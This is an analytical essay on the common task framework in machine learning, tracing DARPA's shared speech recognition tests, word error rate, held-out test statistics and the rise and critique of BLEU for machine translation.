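# The Common Task Framework as a Defence of Benchmark-Driven Research

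## What the common task framework is and what its defenders argue

In the common task framework, many research groups work on one problem with the same data, and a neutral scorer tests their systems on data that none of them has seen. The framework took hold in the United States in the late 1980s, when DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, adopted it for speech recognition and then for machine translation. Some version of it is now routine in machine learning.

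The name goes back to Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of the engineer who led IBM's early work on speech recognition, Liberman describes a "common task method" in which research groups compete on a fixed problem and share the training material, the testing material and an automatic way of scoring. The statistician David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), turned this into a definition with three parts. The first is a public training dataset, in which each entry pairs a list of measurements with the correct label, such as the scan of a handwritten digit with the digit it shows. The second is a group of enrolled competitors, who all use that dataset to produce a rule for predicting labels. The third is a scoring referee, who keeps a second dataset secret, runs each submitted rule on it and reports the share of correct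 predictions.

Donoho's best-known example is the Netflix Prize. Netflix released part of its customer history, competitors tried to predict the star ratings customers would give films, and the winning team received $1 million.

The referee is important, but it is the easiest ingredient to leave out. By keeping the test data hidden, a referee prevents competitors from fitting their rules to the answers, deliberately or not. The referee also makes it much harder for competitors to score ten versions of their own entries and publish only the best.

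Most of these parts are older than the name. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs scanned 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people, and Highleyman then posted punch-card copies of the data to other researchers. One of them, Woody Bledsoe, designed a recogniser using the characters of 40 writers and tested it on the other ten, with an error rate of about 60%. Chao Kong Chow used the same split and reduced the error rate to about 42%. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, credit Highleyman's doctoral thesis with many of the principles that DARPA later adopted. Highleyman's correspondents had shared data and, in effect, a competition, but they had no referee because everyone who received the cards held the whole dataset.

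### Three practices that resemble it

Shared data alone do not make a common task. Liberman's example is the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, which collects brain scans and clinical records and opens them to researchers without setting a task or a metric (the rule that turns a system's output into a number). *Reproducible evaluation of classification methods in Alzheimer's disease* (2018) reports that most of the many papers proposing machine-learning methods for detecting the disease use the initiative's data, but that they often do not disclose which participants they selected, how they processed the images or how they divided the data for testing. Other researchers therefore struggle to reproduce the results and to tell whether a better figure comes from a better classifier or from a different way of preparing the scans.

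The organisers of one competition on dementia supplied the missing parts by holding back the diagnoses for 354 brain scans and asking competitors to classify each scan as Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or healthy. Fifteen teams entered 29 algorithms, some of which had been trained on the initiative's data. The best algorithm classified only 63.0% of the scans correctly, but all 29 could be compared because they were tested on the same scans.

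A public benchmark more closely resembles the common task framework. It consists of a task, a dataset and a metric that researchers use to compare methods. Freiesleben and Zezulka also list a leaderboard, a public ranking of entries by score, but not a referee. Researchers can download the training and test data together, score their own systems and publish the results. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt remarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) that statisticians prescribed locking test sets in a vault and that machine learning researchers put them on the internet.

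The two arrangements are easy to confuse, and Donoho's wording has changed. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, describes "challenges", which consist of a shared dataset, a metric, enrolled competitors and a leaderboard. This definition omits the sequestered test data. Evidence that benchmarks work is therefore not automatically evidence for the framework as Donoho first defined it, because a self-scored benchmark relies on researchers' restraint instead of a referee.

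A demonstration is further from the common task framework, because one team builds a system, picks the inputs and shows it working. The performance may be genuine, but an onlooker cannot tell how the system would do on inputs somebody else picked, or whether a simpler method would do as well. In a 1969 letter that Liberman quotes, John Pierce of Bell Labs complained that the typical speech recognition project was "an experience, not an experiment".

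### What a held-out test estimates

A held-out test set is data that researchers keep out of training and use only for scoring. The reason for trusting it is statistical. Write $f$ for a system, $x_i$ for a test input and $y_i$ for the correct answer to it. The metric $\ell$ compares the system's answer with the correct one; in the simplest case it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The *empirical error* is the average over the $n$ items in the test set:

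$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

This is the number on the leaderboard. What researchers want to know is the *expected error*, the average over the whole population from which the test items came:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ stand for an input and its correct answer, drawn at random from that population. Nobody can compute $R(f)$ directly, because nobody has the whole population. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together allow the empirical error to stand in for it:

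- The test data are independent of the system, which rules out training on them.
- The test items are independent draws from a single distribution.
- There are enough items for the average to settle down.

When all three conditions hold, the law of large numbers implies that the estimate approaches the true value as the test set grows. Weaker conditions are sometimes enough. For instance, some dependence between the system and the test data does not always ruin the estimate, though the margin of error may be much larger and a larger test set may be needed.

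The guarantee covers only the population that the test items came from. A low error on clear studio recordings estimates the error on other clear studio recordings, but not on telephone calls. The guarantee also does not cover construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the property people have in mind when they cite it.

Highleyman's *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962) examined how accurately the standard procedure of the day estimated a machine's probability of error. Researchers tested the machine on patterns that had not been used to design it and took the proportion it misread as the estimate. Highleyman calculated confidence intervals for recognition results that others had published. The paper also concluded that researchers should never use a smaller share of their data for testing than for design. Later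 practice was the opposite. MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

Take a test set of that size and a system that gets 90% of it right. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{10{,}000}} = 0.003$$

or 0.3 of a percentage point. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, which is about plus or minus 0.6 points, so it runs from 89.4% to 90.6%. Suppose a rival system now scores 90.33%. The gain is a third of a point, or 33 items. If the two groups had used separate test sets of 10,000 items, the interval around the difference would be about plus or minus 0.8 points, and a gain of a third of a point could easily be luck. They would need roughly 60,000 items each to settle the matter.

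A shared test set allows a more efficient comparison, item by item. Items that both systems get right, or both get wrong, cancel out, so only the disagreements count. Suppose the new system alone is right on 133 items and the old one alone on 100. If the two were equally good, each of the 233 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either, and the lead would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{233}$, or about 15 items. The new system's lead of 33 is more than twice that, enough to pass the usual 95% test. If the split were 533 to 500 instead, the lead would still be 33, but the standard deviation would be about 32, and chance would often produce a lead that large.

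You therefore cannot tell from two leaderboard scores alone whether a gain of this size is real. You need the paired results, or the same gain on fresh test data. This matters for the framework because, in Donoho's summary of Liberman's experience, progress usually comes from many small improvements, and a change of 1% can be a reason to celebrate.

A common task also has many entrants, and the best of a thousand scores will somewhat overstate that system's accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, a cautious bound that makes no assumption about how accurate the systems are, puts a single system's score on 10,000 items within about 1.4 points of its true accuracy, with 95% confidence. For a thousand systems at once, the margin grows only to about 2.3 points, provided the competitors fixed all thousand systems before seeing any scores. Once they revise their systems in light of earlier results on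 the same test set, the first of the three conditions fails and this bound no longer applies.

### The defence in five premises

Liberman, Donoho and Hardt all defend this way of working, with different emphases and different degrees of warmth. Their arguments, together with the step that would carry them into newer fields, come to five premises:

1. A shared test coordinates researchers and earns the trust of the people who fund them.
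2. The metric makes progress measurable.
3. Gains on the test are gains on the wider task that the test stands for.
4. The framework helped to cause the progress in the fields that used it, and was worth its cost.
5. Research on robustness and interpretability is enough like those fields for the same to hold there.

A robust system maintains its performance when chance, changed conditions or an adversary alters its inputs. Interpretability is research that explains what a trained model computes and why it behaves as it does.

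Someone could accept the first two premises without accepting the others, because a field can have a well-run contest and a steadily falling error rate on a task of no importance. Under the third premise, the falling error rate counts as an achievement, and under the fourth, the framework is responsible for it. The fifth is a claim about resemblance, which even complete success in speech and vision would not settle.

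Liberman is most explicit about the first two premises. He says DARPA's original motive was largely to persuade sceptics that a new speech programme under the manager Charles Wayne would avoid the empty promises of earlier ones. Well-defined tasks with ready-made resources also turned out to lower the barriers to entry, and researchers came to share goals and assumptions. Funders got proof of gradual progress, which justified decades of steady support before there was a hugely popular product. Liberman also touches on the fourth premise, saying that a very large number of small algorithmic improvements accumulated until speech recognition and machine translation became workable in many applications, without any major breakthrough.

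Donoho states the third and fourth premises most boldly. A rule that wins a competition has necessarily passed a test, Donoho argues, and so is more or less ready for use, though a footnote acknowledges that Netflix never implemented the winning algorithm. Donoho traces automatic translation, fingerprint recognition on telephones and voice recognition to decades of work within the framework, and calls the framework, combined with a culture of prediction, the "secret sauce" of machine learning. The central claim is that the fields where machine learning has succeeded "are essentially those fields where CTF [the common task framework] has been applied systematically".

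That sentence reports a correlation, though Donoho clearly means more by it. By 2023 he was making the causal claim openly, and he credited three practices together: sharing data, sharing code and setting challenges. Without them, he argued, recent progress in artificial intelligence "could never have been delivered on the decadal time scale" that everyone had just seen. On this view, particular inventions matter less. If deep learning, the family of methods behind most recent systems, had not taken off in 2012, another method could have taken its place. Donoho also gave challenges alone less credit than before. When entrants keep their code secret, as they did in some DARPA contests, the results may show who won but not why, and a narrow win may be only noise.

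Hardt's support is more grudging. The essay lists common complaints about benchmarks, including that they narrow research, invite gaming, reproduce social biases and rely on badly treated annotators, and Hardt concedes, "All of this is true." But Hardt argues that anyone who accepts that progress in artificial intelligence is real must accept that benchmarks have "in some sense, worked". Hardt makes this judgement in hindsight and thinks the success still needs a scientific explanation, which Hardt looks for more in the ranking of methods than in their scores. Hardt does not assume that the success will continue. Developers train current language models on huge collections of internet text, so evaluators often cannot know whether the training data included the test questions or others much like them.

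Donoho states the fifth premise in a general form, that other fields can adopt the same practices and benefit as much as machine learning did, or more. He gives three examples from outside ordinary prediction. Benchopt, a project in numerical optimisation, ranks algorithms by their running time and the accuracy of their solutions. A contest in medical statistics, with more than 100 competitors and a first prize of $30,000, asked entrants to find hidden subgroups of the kind that matter in drug trials. Another contest, in physical chemistry, asked for reconstructions of spectra from incomplete measurements. All three had a ground truth (an answer the scorer could treat as correct) or something close to one. Benchopt could time a program and check its solution, and the organisers of the two contests had generated the data themselves.

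## How shared tests organised speech recognition research

American speech recognition is the defenders' favourite case. The field lost its government funding in the 1970s, regained it in the 1980s and adopted shared tests during the recovery. The first premise is that shared tests coordinate researchers and win funders' trust. If that is true, the effect should be easiest to see here.

### How the field lost its credibility

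John Pierce was a difficult critic to ignore because he had supervised the Bell Labs team that built the first transistor and overseen the development of the first communications satellite. In 1966 he chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reported to the National Academy of Sciences on machine translation. According to *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (Liberman, 2015), the committee thought existing translations were not very good, wanted linguistic science to come before engineering, and diplomatically advised funding realistic, short-range goals. Funders understood the implied criticism, and American support for machine translation fell to zero for more than 20 years.

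Pierce's 1969 letter on speech recognition was much less diplomatic. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) summarises the scientific part of its argument. People hear only part of what others say and guess the rest from what they know, which is why native speakers can follow a conversation on a noisy train when fluent foreigners cannot. A machine that could type whatever it heard would therefore need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Pierce thought recognisers could reach about 95% accuracy with a small vocabulary and a few speakers, but saw no economic use for that.

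The rest of the letter was about the researchers. Pierce wrote that they behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", building elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons. He thought they attracted money because the subject was glamorous: "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor." Furui says this judgement stopped speech recognition research at Bell Labs for several years, until Itakura, a researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, came and restarted it.

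DARPA, however, began by funding a Speech Understanding Research programme in the early 1970s, in which several contractors used the artificial intelligence methods of the time to work out what a speaker meant. The goal was a system that could handle connected speech from multiple cooperative speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met this goal in 1976. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and misunderstood about 5% of the sentences that five speakers read to it.

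DARPA ended the funding anyway. In *Strategic Computing*, a history of the agency's later work on machine intelligence, Roland (2002) dates the withdrawal to 1976 and says that the field did not seem to be making adequate progress. So even meeting a numerical target is not enough to keep a sponsor.

The programme had a target but no common test. Carnegie Mellon's systems retrieved documents, the contractor BBN worked on questions about travel budgets, and a third group worked on facts about ships. The grammars also differed greatly in how many words they allowed at each point in a sentence, and Harpy's was among the most restrictive. A sponsor could not tell how much of Harpy's lead came from a better recogniser and how much from an easier task. DARPA may have had other reasons for stopping, but a common task would later solve this problem.

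### What DARPA set up in the 1980s

Liberman gives the credit for the next attempt to Charles Wayne, who was on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency. Wayne's design answered Pierce's two complaints. A neutral scorer with an objective metric would protect against glamour and deceit, and compulsory disclosure would ensure that people learned something from each other's systems. In Liberman's description it worked as follows:

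1. The organisers wrote a detailed task definition and evaluation plan in consultation with the researchers, and published it before anything else.
2. The National Bureau of Standards, renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, wrote the scoring software and published that too.
3. Everyone received the same training data, along with "development test" data for trying out their systems.
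4. The organisers withheld a further set, the evaluation data, for periodic public tests.
5. The bureau applied the metric to the results.
6. When the results came out, participants had to explain their methods to the sponsor and to one another.

The early tests were more improvised than this list suggests. David Pallett ran them at the bureau, and George Doddington's group at Texas Instruments built the shared speech database. Its main part, the Resource Management corpus, contained recordings of people reading naval queries and commands drawn from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Pallett's notes for the June 1988 tests, *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, describe how the procedure developed.

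In the first test, in March 1987, BBN reported results on 100 sentences from four speakers. Carnegie Mellon followed about a month later with 100 different sentences from ten speakers. Both groups' systems also had to recognise speech from visitors talking into a microphone. There was no agreed scoring software yet, so three of the laboratories sent the bureau their own. These programs had to handle differences in how the systems spelled words. BBN's system produced "San" and "Diego" as two words where the official list had one, and Carnegie Mellon's sometimes produced "CITRUS-1", apparently a label for one pronunciation of "citrus". Pallett's group combined the most attractive features of the laboratories' programs into a standard scorer, which it distributed for the October 1987 meeting.

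Choosing the test material also took work. In October 1987 the bureau reused some sentences that BBN's system had got wrong in March, hoping to demonstrate progress on them, but nobody completed the analysis. For the June 1988 test, it selected 300 sentences from 12 speakers. Researchers then noticed that eight of the 12 also appeared in material that laboratories might use to train systems meant to recognise strangers' voices. They met in May and agreed on a standard training set of 72 other speakers. The bureau held back its designated evaluation sets and later released parts of them for the two tests of 1989.

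The bureau had less control over testing than the referee in Donoho's definition, who runs every submitted rule on secret data. In 1988 it sent the test sentences and scoring software to the laboratories, which ran their own systems. *Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST*, the institute's later account of this work, similarly describes developers applying the tests and sending back the results. The test sentences stayed secret only until test day, and after that the bureau relied partly on the laboratories' honesty.

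### Counting the errors

The metric that came out of all this is the *word error rate*. The scorer lines up the system's output with a reference transcript and counts three kinds of mistake: substitutions $S$ (a wrong word), deletions $D$ (a missing word) and insertions $I$ (an extra word). It then divides the total by the number of words $N$ in the reference:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

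Suppose the speaker says "show me the fuel level of every ship in port" and the system produces "show me fuel levels of every ship in the port". The system has made one deletion (the first "the"), one substitution ("levels" for "level") and one insertion ("the" before "port"). The speaker said ten words, so the word error rate is 3/10, or 30%.

The system nevertheless got eight of the ten reference words right, so the percentage of words correct is 80%. "Word accuracy", defined as 100% minus the error rate, is only 70% because the error rate also counts insertions. Insertions can also push the error rate above 100%. Eight more in the example would raise it to 110% and leave the percentage correct at 80%.

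There are usually many ways to line up two strings of words, and the software chooses the one with the lowest penalty. Pallett reports a criticism from a researcher named Hunt that the software undercounts errors when a system makes a great many of them, because it finds chance matches and pairs off unrelated mistakes. In Hunt's simulation of a very poor recogniser, the true insertion rate was 100% and the true deletion rate 26.9%, but the software reported 73.2% and 0.16%. On those figures, the total word error rate would be about 154% instead of 181%. For a good recogniser the bias almost disappeared, with insertions reported at 2.46% when the true rate was 2.54%. The metric was thus most reliable for the systems that people most wanted to compare, though it would have understated how much the worst ones needed to improve.

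It also treats all words alike. Losing "the" costs as much as losing "not", or the name of the ship.

### Money and the order of events

Liberman says that the tests allowed funding to start and then helped it continue. Church (2017) goes further in *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, saying that no other sort of programme could have been funded at the time, at least in America.

The dates do not fit this account very well. In the 2015 talk, Liberman places Wayne's idea in 1985 and says that speech recognition had no American research funding from 1975 to 1986. But the abstract of an earlier Liberman talk (AAAS, 2011) dates the common task work from 1987, and Roland says Wayne began managing the speech programme only in 1988. *Speech Recognition* (Baumann, 1986), the proceedings of a DARPA workshop held in February 1986, describes a programme already well under way. More than forty people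 attended the workshop, from Carnegie Mellon, MIT, BBN, Texas Instruments and elsewhere. The programme manager was Commander Allen Sears, a naval officer.

This money came from Strategic Computing, a ten-year DARPA effort begun in 1983 that spent about $1 billion on machine intelligence and the computers to run it. Sears told the 1986 workshop to keep in mind the end objective, "a relevant demonstration of results", and announced that Pallett would manage performance evaluation. The first benchmark test came a year later.

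So DARPA was funding speech research, partly in the hope of demonstrations, before it had a common test. Wayne may well have proposed the idea in 1985, and evaluation was certainly on the agenda by early 1986, but Church's claim is too strong. The evidence better fits the second half of Liberman's explanation, that tests helped to sustain funding.

Strategic Computing offers a rough comparison. In 1987 Jack Schwartz, a new and sceptical office director, reviewed DARPA's artificial intelligence contractors and gave each at most fifteen minutes to justify its funding. Two companies building general-purpose expert systems (programs that reason from rules supplied by specialists) learned that they could expect no further support once their current authorisations ran out. Speech recognition survived, and by early 1990 Wayne's programme had fourteen projects at eleven institutions and held annual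 test meetings that one DARPA director called "bake-offs". Roland reports that by autumn 1989 Sphinx, a Carnegie Mellon system, had reached 94% accuracy on a thousand-word vocabulary with speakers it had not been trained on. An accuracy figure like that is easier to defend in a short review than a half-finished software tool. But speech recognition was also making better progress than expert systems, and that may have mattered more than how DARPA measured it.

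DARPA's work on machine translation started later. In 1991, a quarter of a century after ALPAC, Wayne wrote in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* that this work was just beginning and that developing evaluation methods would be an important part of the first phase.

### What the tests did for the researchers

Liberman recalls two groups who objected to the tests. Pierce's sympathisers thought measurement would not help, because you cannot turn water into gasoline "no matter what you measure". Many researchers resented the supervision, which they compared to "being in first grade again", told exactly what to do and then tested over and over.

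Liberman says the second group came round because the scoring was automatic and the code was public, which the organisers had needed for other reasons. A laboratory could therefore run the test itself on its development data. This allowed hill climbing, in which researchers make a small change, rescore, keep the change if the error falls, and repeat. Researchers who had complained about being tested twice a year "began testing themselves every hour". According to Liberman, this way of working was new to many of them, though it now seems obvious.

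The tests also affected how laboratories dealt with each other. At the 1986 workshop, Sears had told the groups not to duplicate one another's research and to adopt whatever worked, whoever had invented it. Fred Jelinek of IBM, a guest reviewer, warned that the "not-invented-here" habit would be hard to break. Urging laboratories to borrow does little to change that habit. A common test with compulsory disclosure gives them a better reason to do so, because each laboratory can see when a rival's method has outperformed its own on the same sentences and can learn how the rival did it.

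Some groups joined the shared tests without funding. Wayne's 1991 summary lists ten funded participants in the spoken language programme and acknowledges AT&T, which took part in the evaluations voluntarily. The pattern was clearer when the arrangement spread to search engines. An early Text Retrieval Conference had 40 participating laboratories, of which only four were funded. This is probably the best evidence for the coordination half of the premise. A funded laboratory may take a test because its sponsor insists, but the other 36 must have expected to gain something from the data, the comparison of results or contact with other groups.

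Liberman adds that the method reinforced itself. Speech is ambiguous, so a program that interprets it under a fixed scoring rule is in effect placing bets. Statistical methods are good at betting and improve with more training data, which made shared data more valuable and drew more people into the common task.

Liberman counted 34 presentations at a 1983 conference on applied language processing and found none that used a published dataset or a formal metric. At the main computational linguistics conference in 2010, all 274 presentations used published data and published evaluation methods. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, remember the earlier period as one of unpleasant debates in which personalities counted for more than facts and reviewers favoured papers from their own school. They prefer the new regime, but they worry that reviewers now look at little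 besides the numbers, and that "content-free debates" may have given way to "mindless metrics". This drawback is inherent in coordination, because a community that agrees on what to measure will find it harder to reward an idea that does not yet improve results on that measure.

### Does error fall at a steady rate?

From about 30 years of such projects Liberman draws a regularity: error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year, towards a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. One way to write this is

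$$E_t = F + (E_0 - F)(1 - r)^t$$

where $E_0$ is the error rate at the start, $E_t$ the rate after $t$ years, $F$ the floor and $r$ the yearly percentage by which the distance to the floor shrinks. Start at 40%, with a floor of 5% and a yearly reduction of 20%. The error rate is 33% after one year, 16.5% after five and 8.8% after ten. Progress in the first year is seven points, and in the tenth it is about one.

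A regularity of this kind would help a funder judge whether a programme was on course and when to stop paying for it, but the floor is hard to estimate in advance. If the example had a floor of 15% and a yearly reduction of 28%, the first year would still end at 33%, and the second would end at 28.0% instead of the original 27.4%, a difference that ordinary test noise could hide. After ten years, however, the new curve would be at 15.9% and the original at 8.8%.

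Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers about a given topic, shows how this can mislead. In the mid-1990s recognisers got about 43% of its words wrong. Liberman says that by around 2000 progress had stalled at an error rate of 20–30%. Anyone applying the regularity then would have concluded that error rates were near their floor. But in October 2016 Microsoft reported a word error rate of 5.9% on a Switchboard test set dating from 2000, about the same as the rate it measured for professional transcribers.

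With 25% as the starting point in 2000, the average fall is 8.6% a year. That average hides the stall, and two endpoints cannot show a constant rate between them. The fall below 20% is stronger evidence against the regularity, because the test conversations had not changed. Researchers had switched to neural networks and had more speech to train them on. The floor of 2000 was therefore partly a limit of the methods and training data then in use, and the regularity cannot be used to predict when such a limit will move. It fits many past records well, but Switchboard suggests that funders should not use it to decide when a problem is exhausted.

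An error rate of 5.9% does not mean that the machine transcribed speech as well as a person, because the word error rate counts different kinds of mismatch the same. Church and Hestness accept that several companies have reported Switchboard error rates within the range of human disagreement, but they point out that the comparison involves two kinds of mismatch. Two transcribers often differ because they disagree about an unclear word, whereas a machine may differ from a transcriber because it made a mistake that no person would make.

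### Test scores and speech in the field

Recognisers that scored well on shared tests did not always work well on funders' own recordings. Church and Hestness call this problem "Godfrey's Gap", after Jack Godfrey, who observed a large difference between systems' performance in academic bake-offs and their performance on the tasks that sponsors in government and industry cared about. Funding agencies responded by changing the tests, for instance by surprising competitors with an unfamiliar language or giving them very little training data.

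In *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding*, Baker, Deng, Glass and colleagues (2009), speech researchers themselves, call shared speech collections, rigorous benchmark evaluations and cheaper computing critical to the field's progress. But they also describe the same weakness. Recognisers did significantly worse on audio that differed from their training conditions, in many cases even when the difference was slight. Unexpected words were a particular problem, as systems confidently replaced rare names and foreign terms with common words that sounded similar. These words often carry the most information, but getting one wrong counts as only a single error.

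The best-known test sets are still a poor guide to how well recognisers work in noisy places. *Preliminary Evaluation of Automated Speech Recognition Apps for the Hearing Impaired* (2022) considers these test sets from the perspective of deaf and hard-of-hearing people who want live captions. Switchboard and CallHome, a similar collection of calls between friends and relatives, contain little noise or echo. LibriSpeech consists of audiobook recordings, many of which were processed to remove noise and even out the volume. A recogniser can do as well as a person on all three and still fail to produce usable captions in a busy restaurant.

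By 2025 researchers had many tests for harder conditions, but less of a common task. *Multichannel speech enhancement for automatic speech recognition* (2025) reviews methods that use several microphones to clean up speech before a recogniser transcribes it. Researchers in this area still use word error rate, along with error rates for characters, phonemes and whole sentences and about ten measures of sound quality. Some of the sound-quality measures compare the processed sound with a clean recording of the same speech, which researchers can make in a laboratory but rarely have for a real conversation in a noisy room. The choice of data depends partly on money. Well-funded groups are likely to make or buy their own, while others use free or open collections such as LibriSpeech and TIMIT, which dates from the DARPA programme of the 1980s.

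Other researchers design the test around the person who will use the system. *Case Report: Tailored automatic speech recognition in global aphasia with dysarthria* (2026) describes a recogniser built for one patient whose speech was severely impaired by a stroke. To compare it with human listeners, the researchers recruited twelve staff from a stroke rehabilitation unit, who hear impaired speech every day, and excluded the therapists who had treated the patient. Each listener heard 26 recordings, two for each of 13 words. This test is much closer to the intended use than Switchboard would be, but 13 words from one speaker give other laboratories very little to compete on.

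## How machine translation measured progress without a single right answer

Word error rate works because a recording has one correct transcript, give or take an unclear word. But a French sentence can have more than one good English translation. Two professionals will usually translate it differently, and readers may disagree about which version is better. The second premise, that the metric makes progress measurable, is therefore harder to defend for translation than for speech.

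IBM's researchers met this problem early. They built statistical translation systems from the Canadian Hansards, parliamentary proceedings published in English and French that supplied millions of matched sentences. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), Brown and colleagues tested an early system on 73 new French sentences. Only 5% of the outputs matched the official English exactly, but the researchers considered 48% acceptable. The Hansards were excellent training data, but checking for exact matches with their English text missed many acceptable translations, so a person still had to read and judge each output.

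In the early 1990s, DARPA paid people to judge machine translations. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes how the agency first tried a panel of professional translators, which was too hard to convene, and then turned to ordinary readers of English. The readers graded *fluency*, meaning how natural the English was, and *adequacy*, meaning how much of the information in a professional translation also appeared in the system's version. They also answered multiple-choice questions about a text after reading only the machine's translation. This work was careful but slow, and translation researchers had to wait for the next round of readers when speech researchers could rescore their systems every hour.

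### How BLEU works

*BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2002), by Papineni and colleagues at IBM, offered a substitute for human readers. BLEU compares a system's output (the candidate) with one or more professional translations (the references). It counts how many of the candidate's *n-grams*, or runs of *n* consecutive words, also occur in a reference.

A naive count is easy to fool. Suppose the reference is "the cat is on the mat" and the candidate consists of the word "the" seven times. Every word of the candidate occurs in the reference, so its precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any one reference. "The" occurs twice in the reference, and the clipped precision is 2/7. In general,

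$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}(g),\ \text{maxref}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}(g)}$$

where $g$ runs over the n-grams of length $n$ in a candidate sentence, $\text{count}(g)$ is how often $g$ occurs there, and $\text{maxref}(g)$ is the most times it occurs in a single reference for that sentence. Both sums also run over every sentence in the test set, so BLEU pools the counts before dividing.

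Single-word matches mostly show whether a translation uses the right vocabulary, and matches of longer sequences show whether the words are in a sensible order. BLEU combines the precision scores for sequences of one to four words with a geometric mean, because precision falls steeply as sequences get longer and single words would dominate an ordinary average.

Precision alone would still reward a system for translating only the easy words and leaving out the rest. The usual remedy is to measure recall, the share of the reference that the candidate reproduces, but with several references a system could then gain by listing every synonym. Papineni and colleagues instead added a brevity penalty. With $c$ for the total length of the candidates and $r$ for the total length of the references (taking the closest in length where there are several):

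$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \ln p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & c \le r \end{cases}$$

Suppose the reference translation is "the minister did not sign the agreement on friday" and a system produces "the minister did sign the agreement on friday". Its precisions for runs of one to four words are 8/8, 6/7, 4/6 and 2/5, with a geometric mean of 0.69. The candidate is one word short, so the brevity penalty is $e^{-1/8}$, or 0.88, and the BLEU score is 0.61. Another system produces "the minister left the agreement unsigned on friday". This is a fair translation, but it shares no run of three words with the reference, so $p_3$ is zero and its BLEU score is zero, far below that of the sentence with the opposite meaning.

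Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for whole test sets rather than single sentences. A good sentence can score low because it paraphrases the reference, but they expected such accidents to average out over a test set. Extra references also help, because one of them may contain the paraphrase. To check BLEU against human judgement, they had people grade Chinese news stories translated into English by three commercial systems and two human translators. BLEU's correlation with the grades was 0.99 for judges who knew only English and 0.96 for bilingual judges.

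Those figures are based on five data points, two of which represent human translators. Almost any sensible measure would separate poor machine translation from professional work, so a high correlation across that range is little evidence that BLEU can rank two similar systems, which is what researchers went on to use it for.

### What BLEU made possible, and how it failed

Once a laboratory had reference translations, scoring cost almost nothing. Translation researchers could now do as speech researchers did, adjusting a system repeatedly and keeping the changes that raised its score, and they soon automated the process. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) showed how to set a system's internal weights by searching directly for the values that gave the best score on development data. BLEU became the standard way to report a result. *Scientific Credibility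 of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that nearly 99% reported BLEU and about three-quarters relied on it alone.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn had attacked this practice in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006). Among other things, they pointed out that one can cut a candidate translation between any two neighbouring words that do not occur together in the reference, then rearrange the pieces without losing any matching n-grams. A sentence with eight such pieces has 8!, or 40,320, orderings that score at least as well as the original, and most of them are nonsense.

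In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation, the entry that human judges ranked first came only sixth by BLEU. People had edited the machine's output for that entry, which improved the English without bringing it closer to the reference translations. In another comparison, Systran, a commercial system built from handwritten rules, scored far below statistical systems on BLEU, although judges rated it at least as highly. Callison-Burch and colleagues, who reported both cases, concluded that a higher BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for better translation. They still thought BLEU reasonable for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems of the same kind.

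Later work mostly supports this narrower use. Reiter's *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgements from 34 papers. It concluded that they supported BLEU as a diagnostic tool for developing translation systems, but not for testing scientific hypotheses or grading individual texts. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that including one or two very bad systems in a comparison could produce a high correlation even when the metric ranked the good systems poorly.

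For some years, the field's main metric could rise without translations getting better, which is a serious problem for the second premise. But critics could establish this only because some researchers had kept asking people to judge translations.

### Scoring the metrics

Much of that reading took place at WMT, which began as a workshop in 2006 and later became the Conference on Machine Translation. Each year its organisers release new texts, research groups submit translations, and people judge them. Since 2008 WMT has also run a common task for metrics. Entrants submit a program that scores translations, and the organisers rank the programs by how well their scores agree with that year's human judgements, which serve as the ground truth.

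The human judgements also needed improvement. Early WMT judges rated fluency and adequacy on scales, but they agreed only modestly more than chance. The organisers switched to asking which translation was better, and later to scores out of 100, partly from crowdworkers. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-examine leading systems from the 2020 contest, marking each error under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The professionals' ranking differed considerably from the crowdworkers', and they clearly preferred human translations, which the crowdworkers had not reliably done. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowdworkers did.

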